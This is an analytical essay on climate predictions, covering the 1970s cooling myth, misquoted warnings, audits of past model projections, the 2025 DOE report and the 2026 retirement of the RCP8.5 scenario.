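Critics use the cooling entries to argue that climate scientists once agreed that an ice age was coming and then changed their minds. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck tested this claim in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008) by surveying the research of the time. They searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979, and followed up their references. They kept papers that dealt with the climate over the coming decades or century.

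| Papers, 1965–1979 | Number | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing to cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 |
| Pointing to warming | 44 | 2,043 |

The neutral papers predicted no change, discussed both influences without saying which would have the larger effect, or found that too little was known. The survey has weaknesses. The three men sorted the papers themselves, other researchers could not fully reproduce the search, and many of the papers examined a single influence on the climate without making a forecast. But even if all 20 neutral papers had predicted cooling, papers pointing to warming would still have outnumbered those predicting cooling 44 to 27.

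The worry about cooling had a scientific basis. Average temperatures had fallen since the 1940s, mainly in the Northern Hemisphere, and some researchers blamed dust and smoke from human activity. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as much of this pollution could trigger an ice age. Other scientists soon found that their paper had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. Another group studied how changes in the Earth's orbit cause ice ages. They predicted that the ice would return, but over thousands of years and only if human activity had no effect.

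Journalists often failed to distinguish between these time scales. *Newsweek*'s 1975 article on cooling, the one critics cite most, named four scientists, none of whom offered a projection. *The New York Times* published one article that year about possible cooling and another about possible warming.

Some later critics also left out parts of the passages they quoted. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period should be ending and leading into the next glacial age. Senator James Inhofe repeated the quotation in the Senate. In the full sentence, the board put that glacial age "some 20,000 years from now", and in the next it wrote that human interference might already have set the climate on a different path.

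In the Washington Examiner's *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century* (2019), Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute described Schneider's 1976 book as a guide to preparing for food shortages caused by global cooling. But Peterson and colleagues say that Schneider argued for policies that could cope with any change in climate, and predicted neither warming nor cooling.

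Fleck and Connolley, who helped write the survey, did not expect it to stop the claim from coming back. Ten years later, *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth* (Kirtley, 2018) described the tricks people used to keep the claim circulating.

### Three remarks to reporters

In June 1989 the Associated Press reported a warning from Noel Brown, director of the New York office of the UN Environment Programme. He said rising seas could wipe entire countries "off the face of the Earth" unless the warming trend was reversed by 2000. In its heading, the Competitive Enterprise Institute presents that deadline as the date by which rising seas would obliterate nations.

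Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) explains that Brown was not a climate scientist. The studies he seems to have had in mind looked ahead to 2100 or later, and none set a deadline of 2000. In 1990 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of about 66 centimetres by 2100 if emissions were high. Critics misquote Brown when they say he expected nations to drown by 2000, but he did either invent a deadline or repeat one that had no basis in the research. His underlying claim was also too simple, because islands don't necessarily disappear as the sea rises. Javier cites measurements showing that the Pacific atoll of Funafuti gained 7.3% in land area between 1897 and 2013.

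The most famous entry after the Arctic ones is about British snow. On 20 March 2000, *The Independent* ran an article headlined "Snowfalls are now just a thing of the past". It quoted David Viner, a senior research scientist at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, as saying that "children just aren't going to know what snow is". Never Yet Melted's *Sphynx With Snow Covering* (2013) reproduces the opening of the article, where the words "within a few years" are the reporter's, not Viner's. Liddle's short *Spectator* item, *Still more weather forecasts*, and Watts's list both put those words inside the quotation from Viner.

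Later in the article, Viner also said that heavy snow would still return occasionally and catch the country unprepared. A second scientist quoted there, David Parker of the Hadley Centre, was more careful. He said that British children could "ultimately" have only virtual experience of snow, and he gave no date (Mike Smith Enterprises Blog, *Rerun From 2000*, 2014).

Viner's forecast was still a miss. Children in Britain do know what snow is, and forecasters at WeatherWatch noted in 2013 that the previous five British winters had been significantly colder. The article reports that southern England averaged 3.7 days of snow and sleet a year between 1970 and 1995, but only 0.7 between 1988 and 1995. Viner seems to have read a run of mild winters as the new normal, much as Wieslaw Maslowski did with a run of rapid ice loss. The IPCC's 2007 report was safer because its forecast gave a direction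 of change, that European snow seasons would very likely shorten. All Our Yesterdays (2026), a blog sympathetic to climate action, calls the interview "a gift to the denialists".

The third remark is from James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose 1988 testimony to Congress made global warming a political issue. According to Ebell's article, a reporter asked him in the late 1980s what would look different outside his Manhattan office in 20 years. Hansen replied that the West Side Highway, which runs along the Hudson River, would be under water. The Competitive Enterprise Institute gives 2019 as the date for the flooding, about 30 years after the interview, and cites a 2001 article in *Salon*.

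That article relied on the memory of the reporter, Bob Reiss, who later said that he had got it wrong. In his book, Hansen was looking 40 years ahead, from 1988 to 2028, on the assumption that carbon dioxide had doubled. Carbon dioxide is now at 428 parts per million, according to All Our Yesterdays, and would have to reach about 560 to be double its pre-industrial level. Hansen was answering a hypothetical question, and critics are wrong to list his remark as a failed prediction.

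### Fifty million refugees

Some dates gained authority as officials repeated them. *Earth Day 2022* (Guppy, 2022) quotes a 2005 *Guardian* article in which Janos Bogardi of the United Nations University warned that rising seas, spreading deserts and shrinking water supplies would create "up to 50 million environmental refugees by the end of the decade". In 2008 the president of the UN General Assembly, Srgjan Kerim, told delegates that estimates ranged from 50 million to 200 million by 2010. The UN Environment Programme put the 50 million figure on a map. In 2011 a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the same figure for 2020.

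Officials and the press gave the public the figure but never made clear whom it covered, and "up to" 50 million could mean almost any smaller number. Javier replies that by 2017 only one person had claimed refugee status because of climate change, and that a New Zealand court had rejected the claim. This is a poor test, because refugee law does not cover people who flee drought or floods, and most of them stay in their own country. But the prediction still belongs on the lists, because the officials predicted a great movement of people by a stated year and should have defined it in a way that someone could check.

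### Disappearing glaciers

Specialists make this kind of mistake too, even in leading peer-reviewed journals. Lonnie Thompson and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2002 that the ice on Mount Kilimanjaro had shrunk by about 80% during the 20th century, and that the rest was likely to disappear between 2015 and 2020 if current conditions persisted. Woodromances' *Failed Predictions in Climate Science, Part 2* notes that the forecast also featured in *An Inconvenient Truth*. The ice is smaller but still there. The forecast was wrong, though the words "if" and "likely" make the error less serious.

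Signs in Glacier National Park in Montana said that all its glaciers would be gone by 2020. In 2003, Myrna Hall and Daniel Fagre had modelled the glaciers in one part of the park and found that they could disappear by 2030 as carbon dioxide warmed the climate. Government scientists later moved the date earlier because the ice was melting faster than the model had projected. When 2020 arrived, the glaciers had shrunk but not disappeared, and the park replaced the signs with ones saying that the date depends on how and when people act. This prediction also failed, and it can't be dismissed as a journalist's exaggeration, because a government agency printed the date without the doubts or conditions.

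(The IPCC's own error about the Himalayan glaciers is a separate case.)

### Deadlines that critics read as doomsdays

In June 2018 Greta Thunberg, then an unknown Swedish schoolgirl, shared an article on Twitter. She wrote that according to a top climate scientist, climate change "will wipe out all of humanity unless we stop using fossil fuels" over the next five years. After she deleted the post in 2023, critics circulated it as a prediction that the world would end that year. She had written that people had five years to stop using fossil fuels, and had given no date for the extinction.

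But Thunberg's post was wrong in another way, because it repeated an article that had exaggerated a scientist's warning. The scientist, James Anderson, had called for a wartime-style transformation of industry within five years, but had not said that humanity would otherwise die out. He had also forecast the early loss of permanent Arctic ice.

Critics also cite deadlines set by politicians and royalty. In October 2009 Gordon Brown, then British prime minister, said world leaders had 50 days to save the planet from irreversible warming, roughly the time left until the Copenhagen climate conference opened. Prince Charles said that year that there were eight years left. The Patriot Post's *In Brief* treats a more recent claim of six years as the latest in half a century of failed predictions. None of the people who set these deadlines said that disaster would strike on the last day, so its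 absence does not prove them wrong. But when one "last chance" is followed by another, the first was not the last, and listeners can reasonably hold that against the people who keep announcing them.

| Entry | Where it came from | Condition or hedge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite population in 2026 | Research paper | The past curve continues | Real miss, though not about climate |
| Mass famine in the 1970s | Biologist's popular book | None | Real miss |
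| A coming ice age | Mostly headlines, with a few research papers | Much more pollution, or thousands of years | Real press scare, but no scientific consensus |
| Nations lost to the sea by 2000 | UN official's interview | If warming was not reversed by 2000 | Misquoted, though the deadline had no basis |
| New York highway under water | Reporter's memory of an interview | Carbon dioxide doubles; 40 years | Misquoted and not yet due |
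| The end of snow in Britain | Climate scientist's newspaper interview | Heavy snow would return occasionally | Real miss, though the reporter worded the date |
| 50 million refugees by 2010 | UN officials | "Up to" | Real miss, badly defined |
| Kilimanjaro's ice gone by 2020 | Research paper | Likely, if conditions persisted | Real miss |
| Glacier Park's ice gone by 2020 | Government signs, based on a forecast by scientists | None on the signs | Real miss |
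| Humanity wiped out in 2023 | Campaigner's post about a news article | Unless fossil fuel use stopped | Misquoted, though the post exaggerated its source |

Only two of these ten entries came straight from research papers, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's list cites no paper for any of its 29 entries.

### What Rode and Fischbeck found

Rode and Fischbeck, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, studied this kind of forecast more systematically in *Apocalypse now?* (2021). They collected 79 public predictions of climate-related catastrophe, starting with the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the catastrophe. The forecasters put the disaster about 20 years away on average, both before and after 2000.

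The average can stay at 20 years without anyone postponing a date, because new forecasters keep joining. It looks suspicious because a real danger with a fixed date should get closer, and some forecasters did keep moving the date. Rode and Fischbeck single out Ehrlich and Prince Charles. The earlier average is also uncertain, since only 11 of the 79 predictions date from before 2000.

About 43% of the predictions included no mention of uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it far more often than others, and predictions that included it had a smaller presence online. People who learn about climate forecasts online will therefore mostly see confident ones, which come disproportionately from non-scientists. This doesn't prove that admitting doubt makes a forecast spread less, because celebrities and politicians may attract more attention whatever they say and also be less careful.

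Rode and Fischbeck also argue that apocalyptic forecasts have no history of success to learn from and are "observed only in their failure". If 100 worlds each had a one-in-ten chance of destruction by a certain date, about ten would be destroyed, leaving nobody there to record that the warning was right. On the other 90 or so, people would look back on a warning that failed. Any list of past doomsdays that survivors could read would contain only failures, even though the danger was real. An unbroken run of misses is therefore weaker evidence against apocalyptic forecasters than against a weather forecaster, whose successes people would be alive to see.

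The argument applies fully only to predictions of human extinction, and most of the predictions critics usually cite describe something smaller. Billions of people would still have been alive to witness the famine Ehrlich predicted or the loss of Kilimanjaro's ice. When forecasts like these fail, people can count the failures against the forecaster as usual.

The sample also limits what the 48 misses can prove. It includes both scientists and public figures, so it isn't a record of what climate scientists predicted. It also counts deadlines for action, such as Prince Charles's warning that ecosystems would collapse unless people acted in time, which makes the record look worse. And the 48 are mostly the forecasts with the nearest dates. They include a 2005 prediction of disaster by 2015, but a prediction for 2100 is among the 31 that nobody can score yet.

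## How accurate were mainstream climate projections?

The critics' lists include only failed predictions, whereas a track-record audit compares all past forecasts of a defined kind with what happened. Researchers have audited old projections of global average temperature and found that most matched later temperatures well. But a model can be right about the global average and still be wrong about a region's rainfall or what happens to an ice sheet.

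### What makes a test fair

The auditors should decide which projections to include before they look at the results, so that neither critics nor defenders can pick only the ones that suit their case. The projections should also cover years that the modellers had not yet seen. Every climate model contains uncertain numbers, such as those used to represent clouds, and modellers adjust them until the results look realistic. A model may therefore reproduce past warming partly because its builders already knew how much warming had occurred.

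A fair test also separates errors in the physics from errors about human behaviour. Every projection assumes a path for greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. That path depends on economic growth, technology and policy, which physicists have no special ability to predict. Even a model with perfect physics will project too much warming if its users assume too much carbon dioxide. Errors can also cancel out, so a poor model can give the right answer.

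Scientists measure these influences as forcing, in watts per square metre. Forcing is the change an influence causes in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space.

### How 17 old projections did

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) is the most comprehensive audit of this kind. The team searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and carbon dioxide levels, and found 14 projections in 11 papers, the earliest from 1970. They added the main projections from the first three IPCC assessments, because most modelling from the mid-1990s onwards fed into the IPCC's work. They also examined the 2007 assessment but left it out of the main count because ten years of data was too little for a useful test.

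"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" compared 17 projections with observations, each from its publication until 2017 or until the projection ended. The temperature test compared the projected rate of warming with the observed rate and counted a projection as a match if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 matched.

In the forcing test, they compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing. Their measure was the implied transient climate response, which is roughly how much the world would have warmed by the time a gradual rise had doubled its carbon dioxide:

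Implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from doubled carbon dioxide. On this test 14 of the 17 matched.

| Projection | Temperature test | Forcing test |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | Match | Too warm |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | Too cool | Too cool |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | Too warm | Match |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | Too warm | Match |
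| Hansen, 1981, one of two scenarios | Too cool | Match |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | Too warm | Match |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | Too warm | Match |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | Too cool | Too warm |
| The other nine | Match | Match |

Three of the seven inaccurate temperature projections were scenarios from Hansen's 1988 model. They assumed different futures, so they could not all have come true.

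Correcting for forcing helped some models and hurt others. Schmidt (2019) explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* that Mitchell's temperature projection was nearly perfect only because he made the climate too sensitive and assumed too little forcing. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than forecasting no change. The average was 0.69 both with and without the correction.

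The projections from the 1970s are the most impressive, because most of the modellers predicted warming when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades. They worked from the physics of carbon dioxide. If they had extended the recent trend, as Wieslaw Maslowski later did with Arctic ice, they would have predicted more cooling.

The audit has weaknesses. The four researchers were judging their own field, and Schmidt worked at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, though they published their data and code. A projection could also pass without being very close, as the IPCC's 1990 projection passed both tests although its forcing rose 55% faster than actual forcing. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who often criticises climate researchers, objected in a comment under Schmidt's article that Hansen's projection and four IPCC projections could not all be right because they disagreed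 with one another. They can all be consistent with the data if the margins of error are wide enough, but passing is then weaker evidence that a projection was accurate.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

Critics have focused particularly on the projection James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988. Scenario A assumed fast growth in greenhouse gases, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. Hansen's paper called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". From 1988 to 2017, Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred, and its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing.

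Suppose, in round numbers, that the real world warmed by 0.5°C while forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre. Its implied response is 3.7 × 0.5 ÷ 1, or 1.85°C. Scenario B would then have 0.77°C of warming from 1.27 watts per square metre, for an implied response of 3.7 × 0.77 ÷ 1.27, or 2.24°C. The model was therefore about 21% too sensitive, and the rest of its 54% overestimate of warming came from assuming too much forcing. A difference of 21% is within the uncertainty of the data, so the projection counts as a match.

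The excess forcing came mainly from methane and from the industrial gases called CFCs. In *30 years after Hansen's testimony*, Schmidt (2018) points out that Hansen's group designed the scenarios in 1983, before countries had agreed to limit CFCs. He estimates that with the right forcing, Scenario B would have projected warming of 0.20 to 0.22°C a decade, against an observed 0.19 to 0.21°C. His estimate is slightly too favorable to the projection because he subtracted 20 to 30% from the trend. Correcting an overshoot of 20 to 30% means dividing by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22 to 0.23°C a decade.

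McKitrick and Christy (2018), in *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, reject this kind of correction. They argue that converting gas levels into forcing is part of the model, so nobody should adjust it afterwards. Hansen's carbon dioxide levels were also nearly right, with 403 parts per million in Scenario B for 2017 compared with an actual 407. Yet the observed temperature trend was closest to Scenario C, in which greenhouse gases stopped rising after 2000. McKitrick and Christy suggest that carbon dioxide may have had very little effect on the climate since the 1990s.

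They are right that an error in the conversion would be a model error. But they concede that Scenario B overestimated the amounts of methane and CFCs, and those are errors about emissions. Their explanation for the match with Scenario C is also weak. Scenario C's forcing was about 40% too low, and a model that is somewhat too sensitive can still project roughly the right temperature with too little forcing, as Mitchell's did.

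The match has since weakened. According to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, the world has warmed by 0.23°C a decade since 1984. Scenario B projected 0.29°C and Scenario C 0.15°C, so the observed trend is now slightly closer to B. Recent hot years have raised the trend, and a few cooler ones could lower it again.

Other attacks on Hansen were less careful. In testimony to Congress, the climatologist Pat Michaels showed a graph of Hansen's projection with Scenarios B and C erased and claimed that the forecast was wrong by 300%. He had no excuse for leaving them out, though he had some for choosing Scenario A, which Hansen had called "business as usual" in his own testimony, as a reader of McKitrick and Christy's article noted.

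### The heat since 2023 and the "hot models"

The exceptional heat since 2023 has raised the opposite question: whether the world is now warming faster than the models projected. Modelling groups coordinate their work in rounds, each feeding into an IPCC assessment. In *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 article republished by Skeptical Science, Hausfather compared models from the last three rounds with the temperature record.

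| Models | Warming since 1970 | Warming since the early 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Run around 2004 | About right | Too slow |
| Run around 2011 | About 10% too fast | Too slow |
| Run around 2020 | About 23% too fast | About right |
| Run around 2020, without the hot models | Close | Within the models' range |

The newest models did worst over the long period because some of them are extremely sensitive. In these "hot models", doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by more than 5°C, mainly because of how they represent clouds. The IPCC's likely range is 2.5 to 4°C. For its 2021 report, the IPCC produced its own projections instead of simply averaging all the models. Its projections were closer to those of the previous round. Hausfather and others later suggested keeping only the models whose transient climate response falls within the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C.

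The filter is sensible, but it makes agreement with past warming weaker evidence of accuracy. The IPCC used observations to set that range, so the remaining models fit past warming partly because they were selected for it. The older models passed a harder test because their projections were compared with warming that happened after they were published.

Hausfather doesn't think the recent heat has vindicated the hot models. The world has warmed by about 0.4°C a decade over the past 15 years, but that period began with a La Niña, which cools the planet, and 2024 had an El Niño, which warms it. He and his colleagues put the human contribution at about 0.27°C a decade.

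He compares the recent heat with the years 1998 to 2012, when warming seemed to slow and the models looked too hot. Natural variation and a change in how ships and buoys measured the sea explained much of that gap, which later closed. The gap between observations and the models from around 2011 is now larger than it was then, but this time the observations are warmer. He argues that anyone who didn't accept the slowdown as proof that the models were too hot should be just as slow to accept the recent heat as proof that they were too cool.

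In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) forecast a new temperature record for 2026 on the basis that the climate is highly sensitive to greenhouse gases. They argue that pollution particles offset more of the earlier warming than most scientists believe.

The long-term projections remain fairly accurate. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) estimates that human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years. On average, the models from 2004 and 2011 projected that the world would pass 1.5°C around 2030, while the full set of newer models projected that it would do so around 2025.

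### Errors in both directions

Models have been less accurate about other parts of the climate, and their errors have not always exaggerated the danger. Models from the 2000s underestimated how quickly the Arctic would lose summer sea ice. Most models also project that the temperature difference between the western and eastern tropical Pacific will shrink as the world warms, but so far it has grown. Richard Seager of Columbia University, who helped identify this error, told Tandon, Hickman and colleagues (*Factcheck*) that he doesn't think anyone knows what it implies for climate sensitivity.

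The best-documented case of models projecting too much warming is in the air high above the tropics. Models project that greenhouse gases will warm this region especially strongly, but it has warmed more slowly than projected. The IPCC concluded in 2021, with medium confidence, that models overestimated warming in the upper part of this region by at least 0.1°C a decade from 1979 to 2014. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* (2026), Roy Spencer, who tracks these temperatures by satellite, calls this an "epic" failure.

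The IPCC's explanation is less settled. The models may be too sensitive, but they also simulate too much surface warming in this period, and natural variation and errors about air pollution may have contributed. Katja Weigel of the University of Bremen told Tandon and colleagues that models and weather balloons agreed from 1979 to 1997 and diverged only afterwards. This makes natural variation a plausible part of the explanation, though it doesn't fully explain the gap.

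### The Department of Energy report

Spencer was also one of five contrarian researchers who wrote the US Department of Energy's *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose them, and they had about two months to draft it. The Trump administration used the report to support its repeal of the 2009 finding behind federal climate rules.

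The five accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argue that models exaggerate how much, and their case has three main parts:

- **The models disagree.** The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranges from 1.8°C in one model to 5.7°C in another, and decades of work have not narrowed the range.
- **The errors point the same way.** Every model they tested warmed the lower and middle atmosphere faster than the average of the observations, and most of the newest models also warm the surface too fast. Random errors would fall on both sides, so they suspect a shared flaw in how models handle clouds and other feedbacks.
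- **The models fail where it matters.** In the US Corn Belt, all 36 models they examined warmed faster in summer than the real region did between 1973 and 2022.

They also quote modellers in Germany who adjusted their model's clouds to give a sensitivity of about 3°C, so that it would match past warming. This is a fair reason to distrust tests against the past, but it doesn't apply to Hausfather's audit, which tested projections made before the years they covered.

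The range from 1.8 to 5.7°C is not damning, because the IPCC doesn't treat every model as equally credible, as Veronika Eyring, a climate modeller at the University of Bremen, told Tandon and colleagues. The IPCC also uses temperature records, evidence from past climates and studies of individual processes, and it gives less weight to models that conflict with them.

The argument from shared errors is the strongest of the three, because the IPCC accepts that the models' error above the tropics is real. Christy and colleagues infer that the same flaw must affect the models' surface temperatures. But since 1970 the surface has warmed about as fast as the 2004 models projected, and only slightly more slowly than the 2011 models projected. The newest models show too much warming over that period, though Eyring notes that the observed warming is still within their range.

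Schmidt tested the Corn Belt claim in *Spencer's Shenanigans* (2026). He found that the region had almost the least summer warming of any in the government dataset that Spencer appears to have used. Its trend was 0.1°C of warming a decade, with an uncertainty range from slight cooling to 0.27°C of warming. The region warmed faster in 142 of 144 simulations than it did in reality, so Spencer's graph was roughly right about the Corn Belt. But models did much better in the Northwest, and one of the worst regions shows little about the others. Emails that a court ordered the group to release show that Steven Koonin, another of the five, had asked Spencer to answer this criticism.

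The report also misuses some of its sources. It presents the slight warming of the stratosphere since 2000 as something models do not produce, and quotes a 2018 paper in support. The scientist John Kennedy pointed out that the quotation omits the end of the sentence, which attributes the change to the recovery of the ozone layer. Benjamin Santer, whose work the report also cites, says that models do reproduce the warming. Sukyoung Lee, another scientist cited in the report, said it had taken her work out of context.

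More than 85 scientists responded in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025), accusing the five of cherry-picking and misquotation. The reply ran to more than 430 pages, according to Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025). A separate review by the US National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding had "stood the test of time". Judith Curry, one of the five, complained in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025) of "whining and posturing" from climate scientists. Pielke criticised both sides in *Science is Not Team Sport*, calling the two reports examples of how not to assess science.

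### What accurate temperature projections don't show

Global average temperature is one of the easier things to project. George Tselioudis observed in another comment under Schmidt's 2019 article that even models from the 1970s, which had no real ocean circulation and only crude clouds, captured the trend. Their success is good evidence that scientists understand how greenhouse gases heat the planet as a whole. It is much weaker evidence for the parts of modern models that the early ones lacked, and regional projections depend heavily on those parts.

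Tim Palmer and Bjorn Stevens, themselves climate modellers, wrote in 2019 that the current models were "not fit for purpose" for many uses that need regional detail. Christy and colleagues quote this accurately. A global average can be right when errors in different regions cancel out, but the local errors still affect farmers and city planners.

The temperature record also provides little evidence about tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Hausfather's forcing test assumes that warming rises in proportion to forcing, which has been a good approximation for the past half-century. A tipping point is a departure from such smooth change, and a fifty-year record without one can't show whether tipping points exist or whether models would locate them correctly.

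Social harm is even harder to predict, because it depends on how people farm, build, trade and govern as well as on the weather. Dessler and Kopp, who have no doubt that human-caused warming is dangerous, write that "no one knows" what its social and economic effects will be. Most of the predicted catastrophes on the critics' lists were social harms. The forecast of 50 million environmental refugees by 2010 failed in a decade when the IPCC's temperature projections were broadly on track.

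## Can a warning fail because people heeded it?

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it. If engineers warn that a dam will burst and its owners repair it, the dam's survival does not prove the engineers wrong. But the dam would also have survived if it had never been in danger. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to work out what would have happened without the repairs.

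In 2026 climate scientists and their critics argued about RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions. The people who design scenarios for climate models had judged that emissions that high were no longer plausible. Critics said a doomsday prediction had been withdrawn, and several scientists replied that climate policy and cheap clean energy had helped to prevent those emissions.

### What RCP8.5 assumed

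Climate modellers needed new scenarios quickly for the IPCC's 2013 assessment. Researchers therefore chose four levels of forcing for the year 2100 and left most of the social and economic detail for later (Hausfather 2019, *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*). They named each path after its forcing, so RCP8.5 (short for Representative Concentration Pathway) reaches 8.5 watts per square metre. The IPCC's best estimate in 2013 was that RCP8.5 would warm the world by 4.3°C by the last two decades of the century.

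Forcing that high required rapid population growth, slow technical progress and, above all, heavy coal use. In RCP8.5, yearly carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. Coal use grows five to eight times in published figures, depending partly on the starting year and the version of the scenario. Once oil runs short in the scenario, factories turn coal into fuel for vehicles.

The designers chose RCP8.5 as a high case. Its emissions were higher than in about 90% of the published baseline scenarios, which assume no effort to limit emissions.

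### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The label came from the scenario's creators. Keywan Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario" in their 2011 paper describing it. They meant the upper end of the business-as-usual range. Riahi told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four paths without any climate policy, so researchers who wanted to compare a world with policy to one without had no other baseline in the set. The scenarios' planners had warned against this use in 2010, but hundreds of papers and some newspapers called RCP8.5 business as usual. Current Affairs' *'Climate Optimism' Is Dangerous and Irrational* cites a count of almost 17,000 peer-reviewed articles that used it in some way.

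Researchers criticised the label long before 2026. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the scenario's return to coal was "exceptionally unlikely" and might need more coal than anyone could recover. Writing in *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. The University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5* notes that not all climate scientists agreed.

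Estimates of RCP8.5's likelihood varied widely. In one survey, energy experts gave it a 5% chance, assuming no climate policy. A study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus gave a 35% chance that the world would exceed it by 2100, which still does not make it the expected outcome.

An unlikely scenario can still be useful. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, points out that strong warming makes effects easier to separate from natural variability, and that modellers need high scenarios to study a world 4°C warmer. Roger Pielke Jr., one of the scenario's most persistent critics, replied under the article that he had always accepted such uses. Schmidt concedes that consultants and banks treated scenarios as "real predictions", and that a decade is far too long to wait for an update.

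### What changed in 2026

The update came in April, when Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They set out seven scenarios for the models that will feed into the next IPCC assessment. They wrote that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. By plausible they mean having a non-negligible likelihood, which they call a subjective judgement.

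The group released the emissions data on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | CO₂ emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High: governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium: policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
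| Very Low: as close to 1.5°C as is plausible | 310 | 1.6°C |

Critics had begun celebrating in the spring. On 16 May Donald Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Quietly Reverse Climate Doomsday Prediction Beloved By Corporate Media* also attributed the finding to the IPCC. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* argued that the scenario had misinformed a series of costly regulations.

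Most of these reports got the basic facts wrong. The IPCC neither wrote RCP8.5 nor retired it, because a separate group of researchers designs the scenarios. RCP8.5 was also a scenario rather than a prediction, so there was no forecast to withdraw. But the critics were right to complain that many papers and news stories had presented it as the future to expect.

By Hausfather's calculation, the top of the scenario range fell for the first time in this round, after the highest scenarios in the three previous generations had all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming. Schmidt dismissed the fuss on the grounds that modellers update their scenarios in every round, but that understates the change.

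Some scientists still blur the distinction between scenarios and forecasts, which they accuse critics of missing. In September Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the new scenarios in *The New York Times* as a "pretty alarming" round of "forecasts". Pielke (2026) correctly objected in *Fool Us Once* that the scenarios were not forecasts.

### Did policy avert it, or was it never going to happen?

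Chris Smith, who helped design the new scenarios, went further than other scientists when he told the climate news site Carbon Brief in May that RCP8.5 was not an implausible future in 2010, and that "we've now made it an implausible future" by curbing emissions. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle paths.

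Hausfather's September article made a more modest claim. He said the top scenario is now lower partly because solar, wind and batteries are cheap and global coal use has plateaued, and partly because of better communication about what had always been a worst case. He credited real progress with about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the current path.

Two days later, Shellenberger (2026), in *Caught Pushing An Apocalyptic Scenario They Knew Couldn't Occur*, accused the scientists of claiming that climate policies had saved the world. His first piece of evidence was a line calling a 3°C outlook "a testament to the progress in global decarbonization". He dated the line to May 2026, when Hausfather, Peters and Forster quoted it in *On the death of RCP8.5*, but it comes from 2019. They also wrote in that article that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome, even without climate policy.

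In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke makes the opposing case that RCP8.5 was impossible from the start, because it needed far too much coal, a large industry turning coal into liquid fuel, and a slowdown in the long fall of solar prices. He compares the scenario to a projection of his son's height. His son grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16, and at that rate would have been nine feet tall at 28. A doctor recommended good food and rest, and the boy stopped at 6 feet 2 inches, but the doctor's advice was not what kept him from reaching nine feet. Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, calls the claim that RCP8.5 is "no longer" plausible a fig leaf.

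Global coal use grew by nearly 50% in the decade before 2011. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* for 2011 projected that it would rise by a further 65% by 2035 if governments kept their existing policies. That is about 1.9% a year, a rate that would make coal use roughly, or almost, six times as high by 2100. Decades of growth in coal were therefore a respectable forecast in 2011, which counts against the claim that everyone should have immediately recognized RCP8.5 as implausible. The assumption that this growth would continue for another 65 years after 2035 was weaker.

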